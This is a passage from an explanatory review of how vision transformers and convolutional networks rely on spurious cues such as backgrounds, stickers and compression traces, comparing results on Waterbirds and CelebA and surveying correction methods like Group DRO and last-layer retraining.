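| BiT-R101x1 | 43 million | 64.9% | 77.5% | 12.6 |
| BiT-R50x1 | 24 million | 63.5% | 75.1% | 11.6 |

The transformers gained 38 points on average, and the BiT models gained 15. The small transformer is almost the same size as BiT-R50x1, but it is 16.8 points behind with ImageNet-1k pre-training and 10.4 points ahead with ImageNet-21k pre-training.

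Data alone does not explain the transformers' gain. DeiT and ViT share an architecture, but their pre-training differed in augmentation as well as data. Ghosal and colleagues also fine-tuned both with the same learning rate, which may have suited DeiT less well. BiT-S and BiT-M differ mainly in their pre-training data, so BiT's gain of 12 to 20 points is a better estimate of the effect of the larger dataset alone.

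The transformers' deficit also looks larger in worst-group accuracy than in other measures. DeiT-B and the smallest BiT had almost the same average accuracy (85.9% and 86.3%), but DeiT-B's mistakes were more concentrated in one group. When the same bird was placed on another background, DeiT-B kept its answer for 71.9% of the pairs and the smallest BiT for 78.7%. DeiT-B therefore relied more on the background, but the gap here is 7 points, compared with 19 in worst-group accuracy. Tsoy and Konstantinov, who averaged over all groups, also found a small gap, with DeiT-Ti less than two points worse than ResNet-18 on their version of Waterbirds.

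The reversal is much weaker on CelebA. ViT-B's worst-group accuracy was 6 points higher than DeiT-B's, while the largest BiT gained only 1.5 points from the larger dataset. In the preprint, the other two BiT models did slightly worse with more data, but in the journal version's revised figures, both gained more than 4 points. The journal version no longer includes DeiT, so the evidence for the stronger reversal on Waterbirds comes only from the preprint.

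Size made no consistent difference in the ImageNet-1k column. DeiT-B did slightly worse than DeiT-S, and the largest of the three BiT models did worst. In the ImageNet-21k column, every increase in size within a family raised worst-group accuracy. Bhojanapalli and colleagues saw the same pattern for transformers on corrupted images.

### What a network knows before fine-tuning

A network can do badly on waterbirds over land because it has no good representation of the bird, or because it has one but gives it too little weight. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues separated these two causes. They wrote a network as

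m(x) = h(e(x))

where e turns the image x into a list of features and h is the last layer, which turns the features into a class. They discarded h and trained a new linear classifier on held-out images in which every combination of bird and background was equally common. The background no longer predicts the label in these images, so the new classifier has no reason to use it. Its worst-group accuracy measures how easily a linear classifier can read the bird from the features.

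A ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet-1k reached 88.2% on this test, and 92.9% after fine-tuning on Waterbirds. For a ConvNeXt-Large pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, fine-tuning raised the figure only from 94.0% to 94.3%, because ImageNet-21k already includes many of the bird species in Waterbirds among its classes.

The overlap in species makes Waterbirds a questionable test of architecture. A network pre-trained on ImageNet-21k has already been trained to distinguish many of these birds, which probably explains part of the large gain in the table above. The gain could be much smaller for a task whose objects are missing from ImageNet-21k, such as classifying chest X-rays.

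These results also help explain the 68.3% that Ghosal and colleagues reached with a frozen ViT-B and a linear classifier trained on the skewed Waterbirds training set. The much higher figures with balanced images suggest that pre-trained features often contain enough information about the bird, and that the skewed data teach the classifier to use the background as well.

Izmailov and colleagues fine-tuned 78 models on Waterbirds and 78 on CelebA, including VGG-16, ResNet-50, ConvNeXt and several sizes of ViT. They also trained 40 models on satellite images and 40 on chest X-rays. On every dataset except the X-rays, worst-group accuracy with the new last layer rose almost linearly with ordinary accuracy, for both transformers and convolutional networks.

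With the original last layer, the link was weaker. On Waterbirds, many models had a worst-group accuracy of about 20%, regardless of their average accuracy. On CelebA, a ResNet-101 pre-trained on ImageNet-1k had the highest worst-group accuracy (51%), although the largest ConvNeXt had a higher average accuracy (96.2% against 95.5%). A fine-tuned network with good features therefore does not necessarily use them.

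Changing the network and its pre-training can make a large difference to worst-group accuracy, even without attention layers. With ordinary fine-tuning on Waterbirds, a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet-1k had a worst-group accuracy of 68.9%, 20 points below ConvNeXt-Large. ConvNeXt-Large is also a convolutional network, and it matched Ghosal and colleagues' ViT-B.

Izmailov and colleagues used the same default fine-tuning settings for all these models, and they acknowledge that the settings were poor for some of the ViTs. Better tuning might therefore have revealed an advantage for transformers. But their results are hard to reconcile with the claim that only transformers can do well on this test.

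The same study varied the pre-training of a single architecture, ResNet-50. Without pre-training, the network's features were not competitive with pre-trained ones on Waterbirds or satellite images, though the gap was much smaller on CelebA. Pre-training with ImageNet labels worked best, and three methods that use the same pictures without labels came close. The choice of method mattered much less than whether the network was pre-trained.

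### Can a larger network be worse?

In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found that larger models had higher average accuracy but lower accuracy on the worst-performing group. This well-known result seems to contradict the gains from size. A model is *overparameterised* when it has more than enough parameters to fit every training image.

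The CelebA experiment varied the width of a 10-layer ResNet from 1 to 96. The narrowest version had a worst-group accuracy of 74.4%, while the versions wide enough to fit all the training images fell below 40%. The Waterbirds experiment trained a linear classifier on random features computed from the output of a fixed, pre-trained ResNet-18, and varied the number of features. Worst-group accuracy peaked at 73.4% with 90 features and was at most 57.6% once the model could fit every training image.

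These results depend on an unusual loss, which gives each group the same total weight:

L = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓᵢ / p_g(i)

Reweighting divides the loss on each image by its group's share of the training set, so in Waterbirds one waterbird on land counts about 62 times as much as one landbird on land. A small model can't memorise the birds on mismatched backgrounds, so it has to find features that also work for them. The weights make little difference once a model is large enough to fit every training image exactly.

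Sagawa and colleagues found that networks trained with the ordinary loss had poor worst-group accuracy at every size, below 50% on CelebA and about 56% on Waterbirds. The experiment therefore shows that large models lose the benefit of reweighting, not that increasing a network's size makes it worse under the ordinary loss.

Their explanation concerns how many images a model has to memorise. A model that follows the background must memorise the images that contradict it. A model that follows the bird must memorise the images in which the bird is hard to recognise. Among all the solutions that fit the training data, training tends to find one with small weights, and memorising more images requires larger weights. For a simplified linear model, they prove that

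using the spurious cue: ‖w‖² ≤ γ₁² + γ₂ n_min / σ²

using the core feature: ‖w‖² ≥ γ₃ n / σ²

where ‖w‖² is the squared size of the weights, n_min is the number of images that contradict the cue, n is the number of all training images, σ² is the strength of the random detail that the model uses for memorising, and the γs are constants. If the exceptions are rare enough and the core feature noisy enough, the solution based on the cue has the smaller weights.

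In Waterbirds, the background contradicts the bird in 240 of the 4,795 training images, so a network that relies on the background has to memorise those 240. If the network can recognise the bird reliably in 90% of the images, relying on the bird means memorising about 480, and the background is easier to learn. If pre-training raises that share to 98%, only about 96 images are left to memorise, and the bird becomes easier to learn.

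This could explain why size helps pre-trained networks and not others. The example is simplified, but it agrees with simulations in which Sagawa and colleagues varied how noisy the two features were. Larger models did worse on the worst group when the spurious feature was less noisy than the core feature and most examples followed the correlation. They did better when the spurious feature was much noisier or when the groups were balanced.

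*The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021) tested the effect of size when networks are trained with the ordinary loss. They varied the depth of ResNet and VGG, and the width of some networks, with and without pre-training. On Waterbirds, larger pre-trained networks had lower worst-group error. Going from ResNet18 to ResNet152, for example, reduced it by about 18%. On CelebA, size made no clear difference. Among networks trained from scratch, larger ones did no better or worse than smaller ones.

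The experiments therefore agree more than the papers' titles suggest. Larger models did worse when researchers gave extra weight to the exceptions, but better when researchers fine-tuned pre-trained networks on Waterbirds without that weighting. Pham and colleagues tested no vision transformers, but the ImageNet-21k results for ViT and BiT follow the same pattern.

According to the theory in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025), average and worst-group accuracy can diverge because relying on a spurious cue can lower the loss on test data that resemble the training data.

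A recent bachelor's thesis offers weak evidence that larger size can also reduce robustness with ordinary training. Hidayat (2026), in *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, placed black digits on photographs and gave each digit its own small set of backgrounds. In the test images, each digit appeared on backgrounds that belonged to other digits. With eight backgrounds per digit, a small convolutional network with 62,000 parameters classified 71.3% of the test images correctly, while two larger ones with 175,000 and 369,000 parameters classified 13.0% and 26.6% correctly.

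Hidayat suggests that the larger networks could memorise which background went with which digit, so they had less need to recognise the digits. But the largest network did better than the middle one, and the two larger networks also have a different design from the smallest. The smallest network's good score also depended on the loss function, as its accuracy was 33 points lower with the usual cross-entropy loss.

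### Results for ViT-L and larger models

Most of the direct comparisons test no transformer larger than ViT-B. These include the fine-tuning studies by Ghosal, Yang and Lynch and their colleagues, and the medical experiments by Pahde and colleagues. They can't show whether a larger transformer would also have led on Waterbirds or would have avoided the failure on altered X-rays.

Izmailov and colleagues come closest to comparing ViT-L with VGG16 and ResNet50 directly. They fine-tuned all three, along with the larger ViT-H, using the same settings. However, they show most of the results as points on a graph and give no separate figures for ViT-L. They found that transformers and convolutional networks follow the same general trend, so ViT-L's results have to be interpreted alongside its ordinary accuracy and pre-training.

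Pinto and colleagues give separate figures for ViT-L, which did especially well on cue-conflict images but relied on backgrounds slightly more than ConvNeXt. Neuhaus and colleagues' ViT-L outscored ConvNeXt-L, but on test images that probably favoured transformers. Muhumuza and Kalenzi examined where ViT-L attends but not how it classifies.

ViT-22B has 22 billion parameters, about 70 times as many as ViT-L. In *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023), Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues report that it has a shape bias of 87% on cue-conflict images, meaning that 87% of its answers that matched either cue named the shape. People score 96%, and most earlier models scored between 20 and 30%.

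This shows that a very large transformer can classify images by shape more often than by texture, but not that attention is the reason. ViT-22B was also pre-trained on about four billion images, and no convolutional network of similar size and training exists for comparison. A high shape bias doesn't always mean better use of shape, as Kim and colleagues found with their adversarially trained ResNet50. Cue-conflict images also don't test whether a network relies on backgrounds, watermarks or hospital codes.

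### Do web-scale models avoid shortcuts?

Some of the largest image models learn from pictures and captions collected from the web instead of a fixed list of classes. The best known is CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match each picture with its caption. Their training pictures show objects in far more settings than ImageNet does, which might make these models rely less on any particular background. However, web pictures also contain correlations between objects and backgrounds. For example, polar bears mostly appear on snow there too.

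*A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (2024) tested models on photographs of animals, sorted by background. For each animal, the researchers chose two backgrounds, with a CLIP model much less accurate on one than on the other. CLIP models with other architectures and other pre-training data also did worse on the harder background, while models trained on ImageNet were less affected. The drop in accuracy was smaller, but still present, in larger CLIP models and in those pre-trained on cleaner data.

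The choice of backgrounds makes the comparison with ImageNet models unfair, because the researchers selected pictures on which CLIP fails. Older tests often use pictures on which ImageNet models fail, which may make CLIP look more robust than it is. The weakness shared by different CLIP models is better evidence, and it suggests that training data matter more here than the choice between a transformer and a convolutional network.

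CLIP's image encoder, which turns a picture into features, can be either a convolutional network or a vision transformer. According to *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* (2023), the correlation between birds and backgrounds is already present in CLIP before any fine-tuning on Waterbirds. The version with a ResNet-50 encoder did worst on landbirds over water, and the version with a ViT encoder did worst on waterbirds over land. Both groups pair a bird with an unusual background, so the correlation affected both encoders.

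Neuhaus and colleagues' results also give little reason to expect web-scale data to solve shortcut learning. ConvNeXt-L scored lower on their test after pre-training on captioned web images than after pre-training on ImageNet-21k.

### Shortcuts that people cannot see

Large datasets can also introduce shortcuts that no one would notice by looking at the pictures. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, studied traces left by cameras and image processing. JPEG compression, for instance, discards fine detail and leaves faint patterns in the pixels. If pictures of one class tend to be more heavily compressed than others, those patterns help predict the class.

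Cramér's V measures how closely two properties are linked, from 0 when they are unrelated to 1 when one fully determines the other. For JPEG settings and class labels, it was 0.047 in ImageNet-1k and 0.067 in ImageNet-21k. Both values are low, but the link is stronger in the larger dataset.

To test whether the traces affect classification, they compared each test picture's features with those of the training pictures and gave it the class of its nearest neighbours. They did this twice. In the first run, the test picture had the same processing as the training pictures of its own class, and all the others had a different kind. In the second, it had the same processing as the pictures of other classes. The measure is

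Δ = |A_own − A_other|

where A_own and A_other are the accuracies in the two runs. A network that ignores the processing has a Δ of zero.

Stojnić and colleagues compared ImageNet-1k and ImageNet-21k versions of ConvNeXt, Swin, ViT and FlexiViT, a transformer that works with different patch sizes. In all four, the ImageNet-21k version was more sensitive to camera and compression traces, so the effect appears with and without attention. On Waterbirds, by contrast, pre-training on this larger dataset helped networks cope with misleading backgrounds.

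The pre-training recipes differed slightly between the versions, and ImageNet-21k differs from ImageNet-1k in much more than JPEG settings. The researchers therefore created a correlation between class and JPEG setting themselves. They assigned each ImageNet-1k class one of 22 JPEG settings, applied it to a chosen share of that class's pictures and gave the rest a random setting. They trained a ResNet50 on each version of the dataset.

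The stronger the correlation, the more the compression affected the network's answers. With a strong correlation, accuracy fell on the original test pictures but rose on test pictures that had the same link between compression and class. The compression is a planted shortcut, like a white patch or a digit, except that people can't see it. The networks also became better at detecting the camera's make and aperture, which the researchers had not linked to the classes, so learning one kind of trace seems to make a network more sensitive to others.

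Captioned web pictures have similar correlations. Stojnić and colleagues used about 40 million pictures from the LAION collection that still carried camera data, and sorted them into 6,238 topics by caption. Pictures of football, for example, tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. They trained ResNet50 encoders with CLIP's method on three sets of 6.4 million pictures each, in which the link between topic and camera settings was weak, natural or strong. The encoders trained on the set with the strongest link gave answers that depended most on the camera, even though all three sets were the same size.

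## How much does changing the architecture help, compared with changing the data or the training?

On Waterbirds, retraining the last layer of a ResNet-50 on balanced images raised its worst-group accuracy by 24 points. That is more than twice the lead that Ghosal and colleagues found for a vision transformer over a BiT model of similar size. This method requires extra labels, because someone has to identify the suspected cue and label it in a set of images.

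| Change | Study | Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-M-R50x1 → ViT-S | Ghosal and colleagues | 75.1% → 85.5% | +10.4 |
| ResNet-50 → ViT-B | Yang and colleagues | 74.5% → 69.9% | −4.6 |
| ResNet-50 → ConvNeXt-Large, with more pre-training | Izmailov and colleagues | 68.9% → 88.9% | +20.0 |
| New last layer for ResNet-50 | Izmailov and colleagues | 68.9% → 92.9% | +24.0 |
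| New last layer for ConvNeXt-Large | Izmailov and colleagues | 88.9% → 94.3% | +5.4 |

ResNet-50 trailed ConvNeXt-Large by 20 points when both had their original last layers, but by only 1.4 points when both had new ones. The vision transformers in the same study followed the same trend.

Changing the data can have an even larger effect. Park and colleagues' frozen networks had about four times the conflict accuracy when the texture matched the class in three-quarters of the training images rather than in all of them.

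### Giving more weight to the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all images, and the 56 waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of the Waterbirds training set. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), the method that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues tested on Waterbirds and CelebA, instead minimises the loss of the group on which the network does worst:

minimise over θ: max_g L_g(θ)

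Here θ stands for the network's weights and L_g is the average loss on group g. Training on only the worst group at each step would be unstable, so the method gives every group a weight q_g and adjusts it gradually:

1. Label every training image with its class and its cue, and give all groups the same weight.
2. Compute the loss of each group.
3. Multiply each q_g by exp(ηL_g), where η is a small constant, and rescale the weights so that they add up to one.
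4. Adjust the network to lower the weighted sum Σ q_g L_g, and return to step 2.

Suppose η is 0.1, and the loss stays at 2.0 for waterbirds on land and at 0.1 for each of the other three groups. Ten steps would then raise the weight of the waterbirds-on-land group from 25% to 69%.

Group DRO can fail when a large network memorises the rare images. The loss is then close to zero in every group, so the weight given to each group hardly matters, and the network may still misclassify new images of waterbirds on land. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined Group DRO with early stopping or a strong penalty on large network parameters. Under ordinary training, both measures made their ResNet50's worst-group accuracy much lower, so they help only when combined with Group DRO.

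They also add C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of images in the group and C is a constant. With C = 1, this adds 0.13 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.02 for the roughly 3,500 landbirds on land. The extra term gives more weight in training to small groups, whose test accuracy usually falls further below their training accuracy.

Group DRO needs a group label for every training and validation image. According to Delzer and Bender, it has considerably improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA when the labels are correct. There is little evidence that transformers benefit more from such methods than convolutional networks do. In Yang and colleagues' tests, which included two such methods, ResNet-50 had a small average lead over ViT-B when the researchers knew the groups.

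### Retraining only the last layer

Last-layer retraining assumes that a network has learned to recognise the bird but gives the background too much weight in its final decision. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson proposed the method under the name deep feature reweighting. It has four steps:

1. Train or fine-tune the network in the ordinary way.
2. Take labelled images that the network has not trained on, and reduce every group to the size of the smallest.
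3. Freeze all the layers except the last.
4. Train the last layer on the balanced images, in which the background no longer predicts the bird.

This needs group labels only for the balanced set and for any validation images used to choose the settings. Delzer and Bender report that in Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments, a balanced set a quarter the size of the training set was enough to give results similar to Group DRO's. But the smallest group limits the size of the balanced set. If the smallest of four groups contains 20 images, the balanced set can contain only 80.

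Tsoy and Konstantinov's experiment with a digit in the corner of a photograph suggests that the method could work for transformers too. Training only the last layer on clean images would have removed about two thirds of the errors made by DeiT-Ti, ResNet-18 (from 25.3% to about 9%) and VGG-11 (from 52.4% to about 18%). A ResNet-18 with a corrected last layer would therefore make fewer errors than an uncorrected DeiT-Ti, whose error rate was 17.5%. These estimates may be optimistic in practice, because Tsoy and Konstantinov had a clean version of the entire training set and trained the last layer alongside the others.

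### Correction with only eight exceptions

Delzer and Bender tested five correction methods under much harder conditions. They trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch, mostly on 800 images with 200 for validation. Each rare group had only eight training and two validation images. The study shows how much correction can help a small convolutional network, but it includes no transformers or pre-trained networks, so it doesn't show whether a ViT would gain more or less.

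Besides Group DRO and last-layer retraining, they tested three methods that use explanations of the network's decisions. Two of these, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, look for a direction v in a layer's activations that corresponds to the cue, by comparing images of one class with and without it. P-ClArC then replaces the activations a with

a′ = a − v(vᵀa − vᵀz)

where v has length one and z is the average activation of images without the cue. Every image then has the same value in the cue's direction, so later layers can't use it to tell images apart. RR-ClArC leaves the activations as they are, but adds a penalty to the loss that grows when a change in direction v would affect the class score.

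The third method, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), creates new training images. An image generator alters a picture until the classifier's prediction changes. If turning a blond woman into a blond man changes the prediction to "not blond", the classifier has relied on gender. A teacher, either a person or another network, checks whether the hair colour changed. If it did not, the altered picture is added to the training set with the label "blond".

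The table shows worst-group accuracy, with correct group labels given to the methods that need them. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair and the cue is gender. In Camelyon17, the task is to find cancer in tissue images and the cue is a colour cast that differs between two hospitals. Follicles contains microscope images of ovarian follicles, whose size correlates with their stage of development. "Both" and "one" indicate how many of the two classes have a 98% match with the cue. The last row averages all nine tests, including four on simpler images, and is calculated from the reported figures.

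| Dataset | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | Group DRO | P-ClArC | Last-layer retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, both | 38.2% | 52.1% | 55.8% | 39.4% | 38.8% | 35.8% |
| CelebA, one | 40.6% | 67.9% | 66.1% | 43.0% | 55.8% | 41.8% |
| Camelyon17, both | 9.2% | 45.9% | 68.7% | 53.9% | 62.6% | 23.0% |
| Camelyon17, one | 42.1% | 36.2% | 54.9% | 75.6% | 65.3% | 60.5% |
| Follicles | 48.1% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 70.8% |
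| Average of nine tests | 22.3% | 63.4% | 60.5% | 48.4% | 47.9% | 35.8% |

All five methods improved the average, by 14 to 41 points, but none worked reliably everywhere. CFKD lowered worst-group accuracy on one version of Camelyon17, where Group DRO raised it by more than 33 points. On CelebA, Group DRO and last-layer retraining made almost no difference. The smallest CelebA test group has 165 images, which gives a standard error of nearly four points, so those small changes could easily be due to chance.

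Last-layer retraining was at a disadvantage because Delzer and Bender built the balanced set from images the network had already trained on, which Kirichenko and colleagues advise against. They did this to give every method the same data. For most datasets the set contained 32 images, and the network usually classified them all correctly from the start, so the loss was close to zero and the last layer hardly changed. On Follicles, where the set had 93 images per group and the network still misclassified some, the method gained almost 23 points.

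The small validation sets caused a more general problem. Accuracy on a group of two images can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so a poor model can look perfect by luck. Delzer and Bender also tried to obtain the labels by grouping images with similar heatmaps, but this worked consistently only for the brightness of a plain background. On CelebA, it grouped the images by background colour instead of gender. On Follicles, RR-ClArC with labels obtained this way had a worst-group accuracy of 45.8%, slightly below that of the uncorrected network.

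CFKD's first place is not independent evidence for the method. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) had already presented CFKD as their own method in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, and tested it on essentially the same five datasets. In the later comparison, the teacher was a network trained on a balanced version of the data, which the other methods did not receive. This teacher stood in for a human expert, because CFKD needs no group labels but does need someone who can judge the altered pictures correctly.

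### Does correction work equally well in all three networks?

Pahde and colleagues used some of the same methods on the medical images to which they had added artefacts. They report that correction succeeded in VGG16, ResNet50 and vision transformers, but the main text gives figures only for ResNet50, so it doesn't show whether all three improved equally.

For ResNet50, the gains from correction were much larger than the differences between uncorrected networks. The table shows ResNet50's accuracy when every test image contains the artefact. The correction, a reactive version of P-ClArC, changes the activations only when an image meets a condition, such as appearing to contain the artefact.

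| Artefact | Before correction | After correction | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black circle on skin images | 28% | 60% | 32 |
| Timestamp on endoscopy images | 60% | 92% | 32 |
| Increased brightness of X-rays | 42% | 76% | 34 |

Replacing the uncorrected ResNet50 with VGG16 would have raised accuracy by at most 10 points on any of these tests, and replacing it with ViT-B would have lowered accuracy on all three. The corrected ResNet50 kept its accuracy on clean images, at 87%, 97% and 81%. The ordinary version of P-ClArC, which changes every image's activations, reached only 82%, 83% and 72% on clean images. A direction that represents the artefact can also carry medically useful information, which is lost unnecessarily when the direction is removed from clean images.

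These methods need images labelled for the artefact, but Pahde and colleagues show how to reduce the work. They start with a few known examples, find the artefact's direction h, and rank the remaining images by

s = hᵀa(x)

where a(x) stands for the activations that image x produces. A person checks the highest-ranked images and corrects their labels, and the researchers then recalculate the direction. In this way they found rulers and pacemakers that earlier annotators had missed.

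### Teaching a network where to look

Explanation-guided learning uses masks that mark the object in each training image. In its classic form, it adds a second term to the loss:

L = L_class + λL_expl

L_class is the usual classification loss, L_expl measures how much an explanation of the network's decision differs from the mask, and λ sets the strength of the correction. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* compares this approach with using the masks to change the training images, for example by also training on the object without its surroundings.

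The test images show items of clothing on photographic backgrounds. The cue is a coloured square, the type of background or a colour cast over the whole image. Training on objects without their surroundings improved accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average when the cue became random. Correcting the explanation heatmaps gained at most 1.6 points, although it increased the share of the heatmap that fell on the object by up to 14 points. A heatmap can therefore improve a good deal while the network's decisions hardly change.

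These gains may be somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose λ based on accuracy on the same test images. The most effective method also depends on separating the cue from the object. It worked best for coloured squares and strongly correlated backgrounds, but less consistently for colour casts, which remain on the clothing after the surroundings are removed.

In the study, ResNet18 and ViT-B showed the same general pattern, but the transformer had higher initial accuracy and less room for improvement. We can infer little about architecture from that difference, because the ViT-B was pre-trained and the ResNet18 was trained from scratch.

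### Should a team replace its ResNet50?

A hypothetical team uses a ResNet50 to classify photographs of circuit boards as sound or faulty. Workers put a blue sticker on most faulty boards before photographing them, and the team suspects that the network relies on the sticker. One member proposes switching to ViT-B.

For a fair comparison, the team should fine-tune both networks on the same photographs, starting from weights pre-trained on the same dataset. It should try the same number of settings for each and repeat the training several times. Including a ConvNeXt of similar size would show whether a modern convolutional network does just as well. The team can then run four tests on every network:

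1. Measure worst-group accuracy on sound and faulty boards, each with and without a sticker. With 200 photographs per group and an accuracy near 80%, the standard error of the difference between two networks is about four points, so a lead of three points means little.
2. Add a sticker to photographs of sound boards and measure consistency and the false positive rate, which is the share of these boards that the network now classifies as faulty. A plain white sticker of the same size shows how much of the effect comes from covering part of the board.
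3. Train each network again with all stickers covered, and compare its error rate with that of the original on the same test photographs, also with covered stickers. This shows how much accuracy the network lost by training with the stickers.
4. Retrain the last layer on balanced photographs that the network has not seen, then repeat the first two tests.

The table shows worst-group accuracies for four invented outcomes, with ResNet50 first and ViT-B second. Networks trained on photographs with the stickers covered are also tested on photographs with the stickers covered.

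| Outcome | Original training | New last layer | Trained with covered stickers | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62%, 71% | 88%, 89% | 90%, 91% | Keep ResNet50 and replace its last layer |
| B | 62%, 71% | 80%, 90% | 82%, 92% | Switch to ViT-B and replace its last layer |
| C | 62%, 63% | 66%, 67% | 90%, 91% | Retrain the whole network with covered stickers |
| D | 62%, 63% | 63%, 64% | 64%, 65% | Collect better photographs of the faults |

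In outcome A, ViT-B starts nine points ahead, but a new last layer removes nearly all of that lead, so the team can fix the problem without changing its network. Outcome B justifies switching to ViT-B if the ten-point lead recurs in repeated runs and ViT-B also has a lower false positive rate with added stickers. ViT-B would then be better at recognising faults as well as less affected by the shortcut. If ConvNeXt matched ViT-B, the team would have good reason to choose a newer network, but no particular reason to choose a transformer.

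In outcome C, both networks can learn to recognise faults, but after training with the stickers their earlier layers no longer supply enough information to do so, and replacing the last layer can't restore it. In outcome D, covering the stickers makes almost no difference, so the main problem is that neither network recognises faults well. Sharper photographs or more examples of rare faults would probably help more than either correction or a new architecture.

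All of this assumes that the team has photographs of some faulty boards without stickers and some sound boards with them. Until it collects them, it can't build a balanced set to train the last layer or measure worst-group accuracy. The easiest way to get photographs of faulty boards without stickers is to photograph every board before anyone attaches one.
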